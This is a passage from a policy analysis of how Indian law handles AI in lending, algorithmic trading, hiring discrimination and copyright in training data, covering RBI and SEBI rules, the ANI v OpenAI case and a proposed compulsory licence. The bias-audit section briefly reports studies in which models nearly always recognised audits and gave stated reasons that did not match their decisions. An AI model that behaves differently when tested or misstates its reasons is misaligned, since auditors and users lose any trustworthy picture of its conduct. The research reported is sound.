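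The RBI also has a reason not to be too strict. Its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told banks in August that AI can approve loans that humans would have turned down, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. The tailor may be such a borrower. A loan officer might also have refused him because he had no salary slip, and a model that uses electricity bills at least gives him another way to show that he pays on time.

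### A trading algorithm disrupts the market

In the second example, a Mumbai stockbroker trades with an algorithm bought from a software company. After an overnight update, the algorithm mistakes its own sales for bad news and keeps selling. Shares in a mid-sized company fall 9% in two minutes before they recover.

Indian markets suffered a worse disruption without AI in October 2012, when mistaken orders worth about ₹6.5 billion from the broker Emkay Global briefly pushed the Nifty, India's main share index, down by more than 15%. SEBI had published its first general rules on algorithmic trading a few months earlier, and their basic structure still applies. An exchange must approve an algorithm before a broker uses it. The broker's system must check each order's price and size. It must also account for orders already sent before it sends more, a check that should have stopped the Mumbai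 algorithm.

In February 2025 SEBI extended the regime to algorithms that brokers offer to ordinary investors. Each algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange, so the exchange can trace a burst of selling to a particular algorithm and block only that one. Companies that supply algorithms to these investors must register with the exchange, although the broker remains responsible. Providers of "black box" algorithms, whose logic users cannot see, must also register with SEBI as research analysts.

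Advance approval works best for programs that don't change. A broker must return to the exchange when it modifies an algorithm, but a model that learns from each day's trading changes every night. Treating every adjustment as a modification would make such a model unusable, while treating none as one would leave the exchange's approval attached to a version no longer in use. The RBI's June draft addresses this more directly. It would have firms define in advance what a model may update automatically and which changes are large enough to require fresh validation.

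SEBI should be able to penalise the broker without much difficulty. In *Shriram Mutual Fund* (2006), the Supreme Court held that SEBI can impose a civil penalty for a breach of its rules without proving intent, so it is enough that the broker's checks failed. A charge of manipulation is less certain. SEBI's regulations on unfair trading prohibit "knowingly" creating a misleading appearance of trading, and it is hard to say who knew if an algorithm learned on its own that placing and cancelling orders moves the price. Presumably SEBI would first rely on another provision in the same regulations, which prohibits manipulating a price and does not include the word "knowingly".

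In July 2025, SEBI temporarily barred Jane Street, an American firm known for computerised trading, from India's securities market. It also impounded about ₹48 billion that it alleged the firm had gained unlawfully by manipulating an Indian share index. Jane Street denied the allegation. SEBI based its case on the pattern of trades, regardless of whether a person or a program had chosen them.

### SEBI's rule on responsibility for AI

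SEBI has gone further than the RBI by making any firm it regulates "solely responsible" for the AI tools the firm uses, whether it built or bought them. This responsibility has been in SEBI's regulations since February 2025 and covers the tools' output, the security of investors' data and compliance with the law. SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, repeated the principle in August 2026, according to IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026).

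This largely answers Dewan's question in *AI Roulette* about the basis on which anyone could hold an AI accountable for investment advice, because the adviser is accountable instead. If an adviser's software recommends an unsuitable fund, SEBI can take action against the adviser, who cannot shift responsibility to the software company.

The rule does not define adequate care for advisers, and SEBI has been slow to do so. A 2019 SEBI circular, which Dewan describes, already required mutual funds to report how they used AI and what safeguards they had against abnormal behaviour. In June 2025, SEBI published a consultation paper with principles on governance, disclosure to investors, testing, fairness, and data security. The paper proposed lighter treatment for AI that a firm uses only internally.

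Seventeen months later the principles were still not in force. In August 2026 Pandey said that SEBI was preparing guidelines, and Dewan expected them to vary with risk and to require human oversight and a way to stop a system quickly. Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) reported that Pandey said in November that detailed guidelines would come soon. On 21 November Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) still described them as in preparation and cited experts who warned that biased recommendations and weak oversight could cost small investors money.

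SEBI turned its rule on responsibility into binding regulations within about three months of proposing it, but a short list of principles has taken it well over a year. This delay matters less for trading, where the older rules on algorithms are detailed, than for advice. It also weakens the general claim that regulators can adapt faster than Parliament.

### Different rules for similar firms

An app may offer a customer a loan, a mutual fund and a health insurance policy, and use the same model to decide which to show first. Each product has its own regulator. The RBI and SEBI agree that the firm using AI is responsible for it, but differ on much else.

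| | RBI | SEBI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the firm's responsibility for bought-in AI appears | Guidance, supported by binding outsourcing rules | Binding regulations |
| Who approves a risky system | The risk committee of the firm's own board | The exchange, for trading algorithms |
| What customers learn | A warning that they are dealing with AI, under the guidance | The extent of AI use, which investment advisers and research analysts must disclose |
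| General standards for AI | Guidance issued in December 2026 | Still in preparation in November 2026 |

Some of this variation is sensible. A faulty trading algorithm can harm people who never used it within seconds, which justifies outside approval. The RBI could hardly approve every lending model at more than a thousand banks. It is harder to justify giving investors a stronger right to know that AI is involved than borrowers have.

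SEBI's rule is also limited to the firms it regulates. If a registered adviser's software advises an investor to put her savings into one small company, the adviser is responsible. If she gets the same advice from a general-purpose chatbot, the rule does not apply, because the chatbot's owner is not a registered firm. SEBI could argue that the owner is giving investment advice without registration, but the owner would reply that it sells a general service and that she happened to ask about shares.

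### What the bank must tell the tailor

Under the fair practices code, which dates from 2003, a bank must give a rejected loan applicant the main reasons in writing. Since 2007 this has applied to loans of every size. The RBI's code for non-bank finance companies was less demanding. It required them to acknowledge an application and say how long a decision would take, but did not spell out the same duty to give reasons.

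The code does not specify how detailed the reasons must be. "Insufficient credit score" may satisfy it, but would not tell the tailor whether the problem was a missed repayment, irregular income or his postal district. He needs to know this to improve his chances next time.

Under a 2005 act on credit information, he can also inspect his credit bureau report and have mistakes corrected. The RBI has made these reports more current by requiring lenders, since July 2026, to report borrowers' data as of four dates each month, but it has not fixed when bureaus must recalculate scores, according to EconoTimes' *India Sets Four Monthly Credit Data Reference Dates for Lenders*. But the start-up's score also rests on his electricity bills and bank statements, which the bureau's report would not show. From May 2027, the data protection act will entitle him to a summary of his data, but not to an explanation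 of the score.

The June draft nearly fills this gap. The RBI wanted banks to set explainability thresholds for their models, with higher ones for models that significantly affect customers. It defined explainability as a model's capacity to express the important factors behind its results "in a way that is understandable". A bank that met this standard would have an explanation of the tailor's result on file, but the draft doesn't require the bank to give it to him.

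It says that a bank's complaints channel should handle grievances about models that deal with consumers, and that a bank should not use any model that "harms consumer". The ban on harmful models is too broad to help much, since every loan refusal harms the applicant in some sense. If the bank rejects a refused applicant's complaint, the applicant could try the RBI's ombudsman, but the ombudsman scheme has long excluded complaints about a lender's commercial judgment, which clearly includes a decision not to lend.

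Banks have some reason to resist a full right to explanation. A borrower who knows exactly which signals raise a score can imitate them, and fraudsters will learn to do this faster than honest borrowers. That is a good reason to withhold the model's formula, but a poor one for withholding the two or three facts that counted most against a borrower.

### Suppliers outside the regulated firm

A start-up that builds a credit-scoring model, or a software company that builds a trading algorithm, may not need a licence from the Reserve Bank of India or the Securities and Exchange Board of India. The developer of a large language model that both products may use almost certainly doesn't need one. Sectoral supervision can therefore miss the company that made a mistake and is best placed to fix it.

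Regulators reply that they can reach suppliers through the firms they supervise. Under the June draft, a bank should check the supplier's credibility, the model's method and the quality of the data before it buys a model. The contract should give the bank enough documentation to test the model, and should let both the bank and its supervisor audit the supplier. If the supplier will not disclose enough, the bank should limit its use of the model. A start-up that wants to sell to banks therefore has to accept inspection by a regulator that has no direct authority over it.

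This answer is convincing for the start-up, because banks are most of its market and it can hardly refuse them. It is less convincing for a small-town cooperative bank that rents a model from one of the world's largest AI companies. The bank will get the standard contract, and it probably has no employee who could validate the model even with the documents. The RBI's remedy in that case is for the bank to use the model less, which protects customers but does not change the supplier.

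Contracts also do little to reveal a problem that many banks share. The draft acknowledges the risk of relying on a few providers, whose updates can change how a model behaves. If fifty lenders use the same model and an update makes it reject more applicants with irregular incomes, each lender may notice only a small rise in refusals. The FREE-AI committee proposed incident reports and a sector-wide repository of AI systems, which would help the RBI connect these rises, but the June draft has no equivalent of either.

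SEBI has more direct control over some suppliers because it requires those that sell algorithms to small investors to register with the exchange. The RBI could perhaps do the same for companies that sell credit scores, but neither regulator could extend the requirement beyond its own industry. If the RBI found that the start-up's model was unfair to tailors, it could make every bank in India stop using it, but the start-up could still sell the same score to letting agencies.

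## Discrimination by AI hiring tools

The RBI would have even less authority over a start-up that sold its scores to employers, because no sectoral regulator oversees recruitment software. AK & Partners' *India's Multi‑Layered, Decentralised, And Principle‑Driven AI Governance Framework* (2026) lists the regulators with a role in AI, from banking to telecoms, but none for hiring. A rejected applicant has to rely on equality and labour law, for which the Guidelines name four statutes.

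Suppose a private logistics company in Nagpur receives 100 applications for office jobs from group A and 100 from group B. Its AI tool shortlists 30 people from group A and 15 from group B. If both groups had the same chance of being shortlisted, a gap this wide would occur in one or two of every hundred such rounds.

Suppose a hiring tool has no information about applicants' groups, but shortlists 35% of graduates from certain colleges and 10% of everybody else. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In group A, 80 went to those colleges, so the tool shortlists 28 of them and 2 of the other 20. In group B, only 20 did, so it shortlists 7 of them and 8 of the other 80. The shortlisting rate is therefore 30% for group A and 15% for group B, even though two graduates of the same college have the same chance whichever group they belong to. A preference for certain postcodes could produce a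 similar gap.

Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage and the employer cannot justify the rule. Whether the applicants in group B have a claim depends on who they are.

### What the four statutes cover

| Statute | Does it cover private recruitment? | Must the employer intend to discriminate? | Who enforces it? | Penalty or remedy |
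|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code on Wages, 2019 (sex) | Yes | The text does not say | Labour inspectors, government officers and magistrates | Fine of up to ₹20,000 for a first offence |
| Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016 | Probably | No | Disability commissioners and criminal courts | Commissioner's recommendation; fine of up to ₹10,000 for a first offence |
| Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019 | Yes | The text does not say | The employer's own complaint officer, then the courts | No specific penalty for refusing a job |
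| Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989 | Only if the conduct is one of the listed offences | Probably | Police and special courts | Six months to five years in prison and a fine, with state relief for victims |

The Code on Wages' ban on sex discrimination took effect on 21 November 2025, 16 days after MeitY released the Guidelines, according to India Code's *The Code on Wages, 2019* (2019). The ban replaced a similar one in a 1976 act. Some states have their own rules. According to WageIndicator's *Fair Treatment*, Maharashtra bars shops and commercial establishments from discriminating against women in recruitment, while Andhra Pradesh has no state provision.

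### If group B is women

The Code forbids employers from discriminating "on the ground of sex while recruiting". The company would argue that it chose applicants by college, not sex. The women would reply that the effect is what matters. The Code does not define discrimination, so a court would have to decide.

A rejected applicant would struggle to get her case before a court. Only an employee, her trade union or an inspector can claim money under the Code, which defines an employee as someone already employed for wages. Compensation can reach ten times what an employer owes, but the company owes a rejected applicant no wages. She also can't start a prosecution herself and would have to persuade an inspector or another authorised official to do so.

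For a first breach, the inspector must give the company time to comply before prosecuting. If the company changes the tool by the deadline, it pays nothing. It could also try to blame the tool's developer, because the Code lets an employer escape liability by proving that it took due care and that someone else committed the offence without its knowledge. That defence looks weak because the developer was not recruiting anyone.

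### If group B is disabled people

Inaccessible campuses could easily produce the same pattern for disabled applicants. These applicants have the best legal argument because the 2016 act defines discrimination as a distinction, exclusion or restriction that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing equal rights. They can therefore rely on the gap between 30 and 15 without proving that anyone intended it. The company must then show that its preference for certain colleges is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It might manage this for a specialised engineering job, but probably not for general office work.

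The company's best reply is that the act's specific ban on discrimination in employment names only government establishments, which suggests that Parliament left private hiring out. The applicants can point to the act's general ban, which has no such limit, and to the 2017 rules made under the act. Those rules require a private employer with at least 20 staff to act on a complaint of disability discrimination or explain in writing why its conduct was proportionate. Most rejected applicants can't get a written explanation at all, though this one need not describe how the tool works. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a disability commissioner can investigate but can only make recommendations to the company.

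Transgender applicants have a clearer right, because the 2019 act expressly bans discrimination in recruitment by any establishment. In *Jane Kaushik* (2025), the Supreme Court ordered a private school to compensate a transgender teacher for refusing to let her start work. The school knew it was turning her away because she was transgender, but the act does not say whether a neutral rule with unequal effects also counts as discrimination. Few employers receive enough applications from transgender people to detect such effects statistically.

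### If group B is a caste or a religion

The committee also cited the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989, which makes it a crime for someone outside those groups to obstruct or prevent a member from taking a job that is open to others. The offence fits a manager who tells a guard to turn away Dalit (Scheduled Caste) applicants, but it hardly fits a company that did not know its applicants' castes and used software that ranked their colleges.

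The committee left out the Protection of Civil Rights Act, 1955, which punishes anyone who keeps a person out of a job on the ground of "untouchability". If the victim belongs to a Scheduled Caste, the court presumes that this was the ground unless the accused proves otherwise. The presumption would help in a case against the manager, but a court would have to interpret untouchability very broadly to cover a ranking of colleges. Neither act protects the many disadvantaged castes outside the Scheduled lists.

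Muslim or Christian applicants have even less legal protection. None of the four statutes covers religion, and no general act of Parliament forbids private employers from rejecting people because of their faith. When a Mumbai diamond exporter told a Muslim graduate in 2015 that it hired only non-Muslims, the police opened a case under a penal provision on assertions that harm national integration. The provision covers what a person says or publishes, so an employer that rejects the same graduate without giving a reason, or buys a tool that does so, is unlikely to breach it.

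### Why the Constitution helps mainly against the state

If the Nagpur employer were a government department, all these applicants could go to the High Court. Articles 14 to 16 of the Constitution guarantee equality before the law and equal opportunity in public employment, and forbid the state from discriminating on grounds including religion, caste and sex.

The Supreme Court recognised indirect discrimination under these articles in *Nitisha* (2021), a case about the army's criteria for giving women officers permanent commissions. It borrowed a two-step test from Canada. A court first asks whether a rule disproportionately affects a group, and then whether the rule reinforces or worsens that group's disadvantage. The claimant does not have to prove intent. In a 2025 case on visually impaired candidates for judicial posts, the Court applied similar reasoning to rigid cut-offs and procedural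 barriers. Group B could use the figures of 30 and 15 for the first step, and evidence about who gets into the favoured colleges for the second.

Both cases concerned public employment. A few constitutional rights also bind private parties, including the abolition of untouchability in Article 17 and the right of access to shops and restaurants in Article 15(2). In *Kaushal Kishor* (2023), a majority of the Court held that people can also enforce the rights to free speech and to life and liberty against private parties. It did not extend this to equality in private hiring, and the wording of Articles 14 to 16 makes that harder because they address the state or public employment.

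A judge could still use *Nitisha* to interpret "on the ground of sex" in the Code on Wages as covering a rule's effects. The argument is sensible, but the company would answer that courts read provisions with criminal penalties narrowly.

### Evidence of bias in AI models

Human recruiters are a poor standard for judging AI hiring tools. For a study published in 2007, Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell sent matched applications to private employers in India. The odds of a positive reply were about a third lower for Dalit names than for upper-caste Hindu names, and about two thirds lower for Muslim names.

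Early versions of ChatGPT also shortlisted too few candidates with Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe surnames. Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, ran 1,000 shortlisting rounds. In each, they gave the model 12 engineering résumés and asked it to choose three: four résumés had Scheduled Caste surnames, four had Scheduled Tribe surnames and four had other surnames. Equal treatment would have given the first two groups two thirds of the places. GPT-3.5 gave them 16%, and GPT-4 gave them 36%. When the researchers began by showing the models three earlier hires, one from each group, these shares rose to 57% and 63%.

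Tests of newer models have found less caste bias. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) put different names on résumés for 14 jobs and had four open-weight models score them. They found no statistically significant difference between Scheduled Caste or Tribe surnames and others. Some individual scores differed sharply. One model scored the same weakened résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". The researchers chose such pairs after seeing the scores, and some showed the opposite gap, so the pairs are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias.

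*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no significant effect from changing the caste, gender or region suggested by names in 100 Indian interview transcripts. But two models scored the Indian transcripts lower than 100 transcripts from the UK and Ireland, even with identifying details removed. The Indian speakers were all students aged 18 to 23, while the UK and Irish speakers spoke English as their first language and were often older, so experience may explain part of the gap.

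These results are less reassuring for group B than they seem. A test that changes only the surname would not detect the problem with the Nagpur tool, because the college stays the same. Removing names would not help either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), a study set in Singapore, notes that anonymised résumés still list languages, hobbies and volunteering, which can reveal a person's background.

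Models' answers vary more when users state their identity outright. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) put 39,150 prompts to nine models, asking what salary, pay rise, counter-offer or freelance price was appropriate. The prompts varied one detail at a time, such as caste, religion or disability. Pairs of otherwise identical prompts produced figures 20.2% apart on average, ranging from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. On religion, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Jains over Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 treated the main religions much more alike. The averages count gaps in either direction, so they include some inconsistency that favours no group. The study tested advice to workers, so its results might not apply to employers' shortlists.

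Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several open models whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman for jobs in 332,044 real advertisements. Most tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs.

### Why applicants would struggle to prove a case

An applicant in group B sees only her own rejection email. None of the four statutes requires the company to tell her that it used an AI tool. From May 2027, the data protection act may entitle her to a summary of her own data, but she needs the results for all 200 applicants to compare her group with the others. The Right to Information Act does not generally give her access to a private company's records.

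The company may not know the results by group either, because private employers seldom record caste or religion. Researchers often infer caste from surnames using census data, which gives only probabilities. If the company asked the tool why it rejected her, the answer might not help, since Roy and colleagues found that models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions.

Rules on the burden of proof could make up for some of this. In the European Union, once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. India's Code on Wages shifts the burden to the employer only in disputes about unpaid wages and similar sums.

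### An equality law or compulsory audits

One remedy is a general law against discrimination that covers private employers. Shashi Tharoor, an opposition MP, proposed one in his Anti-Discrimination and Equality Bill, 2016, which covered indirect discrimination but lapsed. Such a law would apply equally to the Nagpur tool and a prejudiced manager, and would give Muslim applicants a claim they now lack. The usual objections are the cost of litigation and the burden on small firms, which Parliament could reduce by exempting the smallest employers. A more serious weakness is that applicants would need evidence to use the law.

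Compulsory audits would provide some evidence of whether AI hiring tools discriminate. Bias audits are still voluntary in India, but New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission one every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Compliance looks poor. Researchers who checked 391 employers in the law's first months found only 18 published audits.

Audits can also mislead. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic effect after correction for multiple testing. But the models favoured whichever candidate came first by as much as any demographic effect measured, and they nearly always recognised an obvious audit. Roy and colleagues found that their models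 favoured the second résumé instead. An auditor who ignores the order of candidates could therefore mistake an order effect for demographic bias, or miss bias that the order effect hides. Counting whom the employer shortlists requires no artificial test and would expose the Nagpur tool's preference for certain colleges.

The equality law is more important than the audit duty because, without it, an audit could show that the tool shortlists Muslims at half the rate of other applicants, but the company would have no clear legal duty to change it. If India had an equality law, a fairly modest audit duty might be enough, requiring employers to tell applicants about the tool, keep its results and report shortlisting rates by group. Employers would need data on caste and religion to report these rates, and a prejudiced recruiter could misuse it. Applicants could instead give those details voluntarily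 to an outside auditor, who would keep them from both the recruiter and the tool.

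## Copyrighted works used to train AI models

The drafting committee expected the government to amend the Copyright Act, 1957. According to AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), the committee thought most AI training probably infringed copyright because the act's "fair dealing" exceptions were too narrow, and it suggested exploring a new exception for text and data mining. It left the decision to another committee, which the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) had set up in April 2025. Copyright is therefore a good test of whether India can fill a known gap by amending one existing act.

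### Which steps in training make a copy

Suppose a writer in Lucknow publishes forty Hindi short stories free on her website and sells a novel as an e-book. A developer's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads the stories. The developer filters out unsuitable pages, splits the remaining text into short numbered pieces called tokens, and trains a model on them.

Section 14 of India's Copyright Act gives a writer the exclusive right to reproduce her stories, and since 1994 this has included storing them electronically. Downloading the stories to train a model therefore makes a copy, and saving them as tokens probably does too. Deleting the files after training doesn't undo the copying.

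It is less clear whether the finished model is also a copy. As with the nurse's personal data, the writer has a much better argument if the model can reproduce her text. If it has only learned Hindi grammar and some common plots, it contains little that copyright protects, because copyright covers how an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. The model's answer to a user infringes only if it reproduces a substantial part of her text.

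These rules bind whoever makes the copy, usually the developer. A company that only rents the model has not copied the writer's stories, unless its chatbot fetches them from her website to answer a question. No regulator enforces her rights, so she would have to sue for an injunction, damages or a share of the profits, although knowing infringement is also a crime.

### The limits of fair dealing

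Section 52 lists acts that do not infringe copyright. The most relevant clause, 52(1)(a), allows fair dealing with a work for private or personal use (including research), criticism or review, and reporting current events. American "fair use" is more open-ended, because a court can excuse copying for any purpose after weighing factors such as the effect on the market for the original work. An Indian court must first find that the copying was for one of the listed purposes.

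Training an AI model does not fit neatly within section 52's exceptions to copyright. The developer is not reviewing the works it copies or reporting the news, so it has to argue that it copied them for private use or research, even though it sells access to the resulting model. A separate exception for transient storage covers the copies a network makes while delivering a web page, but probably not a dataset that a developer keeps for months. In February 2024, the commerce ministry said that developers needed permission for commercial use outside section 52's exceptions, according to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*.

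A text-and-data-mining exception would let developers copy works to analyse them by computer. The European Union allows this for commercial purposes if the developer has lawful access and the copyright owner has not opted out. Singapore also allows commercial mining but does not let owners opt out, while Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research.

If India adopted the European exception, the developer would no longer have to argue about the meaning of "private" or "research". If the writer objected to the use of her stories for training, she would have to put a machine-readable notice on her website, and she would not be paid for any stories she left available. The exception would still not allow a chatbot to reproduce a whole story for its users.

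### ANI's case against OpenAI

In November 2024 ANI, which supplies news to other outlets, became the first Indian media organisation to sue OpenAI for copyright infringement. It asked the court to stop OpenAI from storing or using its work, and to stop ChatGPT from accessing ANI stories on ANI's own site and its subscribers' sites, according to the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024). OpenAI told the court that it had blocked ANI's domain from future training in October 2024. The block did not cover newspaper sites that reprint ANI's stories.

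ANI made two copyright claims, one about the copying and storage of its articles for training and the other about ChatGPT's answers. It also complained that ChatGPT invented news and cited ANI as the source.

According to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, OpenAI argued that it did no training in India, that copyright does not protect facts, and that training is like reading. It accused ANI of pasting excerpts from its own articles into prompts to make ChatGPT repeat them, and argued that ANI had shown no loss of revenue. Three industry bodies for publishers and record companies intervened on ANI's side. Three other groups, including the Indian AI start-up Flux Labs, supported OpenAI.

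Justice Amit Bansal framed four questions at the first hearing. He answered them provisionally on 24 July 2026, when he refused the interim injunction.

| Question | Provisional answer |
|---|---|
| Does storing ANI's news to train ChatGPT infringe copyright? | No. Storage is copying, but fair dealing excuses it |
| Does using ANI's material to answer users infringe copyright? | ANI had not shown that it did |
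| Does section 52 protect OpenAI's use? | Yes |
| Can an Indian court hear the case when the servers are in the United States? | Yes |

### How the judge applied section 52

According to *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a commentary by the Indian intellectual property firm Intepat, the judge required OpenAI to show that it stored the articles for a purpose listed in section 52(1)(a) and that its dealing with them was fair.

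The judge held that commercial use can qualify under this clause of section 52, because Parliament expressly limited another clause to non-commercial use but not this one. He held that "private" can describe a company's use as well as an individual's. He found OpenAI's use private because the articles stayed in a closed space where its models could process them but nobody could read or download them. He also held that research no longer requires a human researcher.

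To assess fairness, he asked whether OpenAI had used the articles only for training, whether it had harmed ANI's market and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. He found no evidence that OpenAI had used the articles for anything else or that ANI had lost subscribers. For news, ChatGPT gave only a summary or snippet and referred users to ANI's website. He counted help with education, translation and disability among ChatGPT's public benefits.

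His point about commercial use is a reasonable reading of the statute, but his interpretation of "private" is harder to accept. A company that copies articles to build a product for the public keeps them private only in the sense that it doesn't publish the copies. Almost any internal copying by a company could pass that test, which would leave fairness as the only real limit. In its appeal, ANI argues that section 52 does not permit commercial exploitation on this scale, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

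ANI's evidence was also weak because its examples of ChatGPT's answers involved articles published after the models' training data ended, so they could not show that the models had memorised anything. The judge thought ChatGPT had probably fetched the articles from the web when asked, and he found its answers too different from the originals to infringe. He considered fair dealing for the training claim only because OpenAI admitted storing ANI's work at least temporarily. He considered a Munich case that OpenAI had lost to be different because ordinary prompts there had produced song lyrics word for word.

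The ruling therefore settles less than the headlines suggested. The judge left the question of memorisation for the trial and did not decide whether fair dealing covers material taken from pirate sites or from behind a paywall. A developer could cite the ruling to defend using the Lucknow writer's free stories, but would find it much harder to defend taking her novel from a pirate library.

Creators may also become more careful about quoting a licence fee. In October 2024, ANI offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million. The judge treated the offer as evidence that money could compensate ANI, which made an injunction harder to justify.

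### The appeal and training abroad

ANI appealed, and in September two appeal judges told OpenAI to respond. On 21 November 2026 OpenAI challenged the part of the ruling it had lost, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). The judges were due to hear the appeal on 5 December, and the full trial is still to come.

OpenAI argues that Indian copyright law does not cover training on servers abroad. Justice Bansal had treated storage in the United States as the last step of a process that began when OpenAI accessed ANI's articles from India. He reasoned that developers could otherwise escape Indian law by moving that last step offshore. OpenAI replies that accessing an article does not in itself infringe copyright and that all the acts in the training claim happened outside India. ANI answers that training begins with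 taking content from its Indian website.

If OpenAI wins this point, foreign developers could train abroad on Indian works without relying on section 52, while an Indian start-up that trains in India would still need an exception or a licence. That would work against the government's aim of having India build its own models.

### The proposal for a compulsory licence

DPIIT's committee published the first part of its working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment*, on 8 December 2025. The committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed and require them to pay royalties to its owners (LiveLaw, *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). Creators would have no right to opt out (Bansal, 2025, *DPIIT Committee Proposes Mandatory AI Licensing Model With Royalties And No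 Opt-Out*). The committee did not decide whether fair dealing already covers training (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*).

A developer would pay royalties once it commercialised its AI system. The royalty would be a percentage of the system's global revenue, and a government-appointed panel would set the rate. Developers that had already trained and sold their models would owe royalties too. A new central body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect and distribute the money. Rights holders would run its board, according to Creative First, a website for the creative industries.

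The committee did not set a rate. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a developer with revenue of ₹10 billion would pay ₹100 million. If CRCAT divided that equally among two million registered works, each would earn ₹50, and the Lucknow writer would receive ₹2,000 for her forty stories. Under a real formula, a novel would presumably earn more than a short story, and someone would have to set the difference.

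With the licence, the writer would not have to prove that a developer had used a particular story, which is difficult when she cannot see the developer's training data. A start-up could train on millions of works without negotiating with each owner. The committee's plan involves only one licence, so it avoids Justice Bansal's concern that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources.

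Technology companies wanted a free mining exception and creators wanted voluntary licensing, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). The committee rejected both. It thought that free use would weaken the incentive to create. It also objected that a mining exception would leave small creators with little control or compensation, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*. The objection about compensation is sound, but the one about control counts against the committee's own plan, because a European writer can refuse to let commercial developers mine her work and an Indian writer could not under that plan.

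### Objections from industry and creators

Nasscom, the technology industry's main trade body, sat on the committee and dissented. It argued that compulsory royalties would amount to a tax on innovation, and it wanted a text and data mining exception that let copyright owners opt out. Deccan Herald's *AI and copyright one licence many problems* proposes a similar approach, with commercial contracts for proprietary datasets, and argues that the committee's plan could stall innovation without helping creators.

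A royalty based on revenue is simple to administer but crude. A developer that trained mostly on out-of-copyright books could owe the same percentage as one that copied every news site in India. Basing the royalty on global revenue would also make a foreign company pay India a share of its revenue from other countries. The company might keep its product out of India or contest the bill.

Opt-outs can fail when copies of a work appear on sites its owner doesn't control. ANI can block crawlers from its own website, but it depends on each of its subscribers to do the same. The Lucknow writer could reserve her rights on her own site and still find her stories in a training set because a fan had reposted them.

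Creators object mainly to losing the right to refuse the use of their work. A poet who does not want an AI model to imitate her would have to accept a royalty instead. Large publishers would also lose bargaining power, since a developer that can legally train on their archives has little reason to pay more for permission. The plan is more attractive to obscure writers whom no developer would negotiate with, provided they know they can claim royalties.

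The July ruling made a compromise harder. When training looked likely to infringe copyright, developers might have paid a modest royalty in return for legal certainty. If the appeal judges uphold the ruling, developers will probably resist the licence more, because it would charge them for copying they can already do for free. If ANI wins the appeal, they may want the licence. The government therefore has some reason to wait for the courts, although it set up the committee to provide its own answer.

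Parliament would also have to consider OpenAI's argument about training abroad. A royalty that applied only to copying in India would miss most of the largest developers. Tying the royalty to the sale of AI services in India would include them.

### The overdue second paper

The committee had promised its second paper, on copyright in works made with AI, by February 2026. It had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The delay does not itself prevent Parliament from acting on training, because the second paper concerns AI's output. But in late November ANI and OpenAI were still arguing about the existing section 52.

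In under three years, Indian official bodies have given four different answers on whether developers may train AI models on copyrighted works without permission.

| Body | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce ministry | February 2024 | Not for commercial use, unless a section 52 exception applies |
| MeitY's drafting committee | November 2025 | Probably not, in most cases |
| DPIIT's committee | December 2025 | Left open |
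| Delhi High Court | July 2026 | Yes, provisionally and on ANI's facts |

Copyright should have been one of the easier targeted amendments for the drafting committee, since the government knew which act to change, had put one department in charge and had a detailed proposal within about eight months. The work then slowed. Deciding whether developers should pay creators, and how much, is harder than drafting the amendment.

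Even with a dedicated AI law, India would still have to decide how copyright law should treat AI training, and the AI law might not address the question. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. A separate 2019 copyright directive governs whether the copying is legal, and courts are still interpreting it. India's consultation on an AI law is late.

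The delay favours developers, who can keep training and cite the July ruling if someone sues, while creators receive nothing unless they negotiate their own licences. Retrospective royalties would compensate creators for some of what they lose, but only if Parliament enacts them while developers still have revenue to share.

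## Compensation when an AI system makes a harmful mistake

The table of seven harms in the Guidelines has no row for physical injury, although Indian hospitals already use AI to read medical scans. Suppose a woman in Jaipur with a persistent cough pays a private hospital ₹4,000 for a chest CT scan. The hospital runs the scan through an AI tool that marks suspicious spots. The tool marks nothing, and the radiologist signs a report saying her lungs are clear. Fourteen months later, another hospital finds a tumour that is also visible on the first scan.

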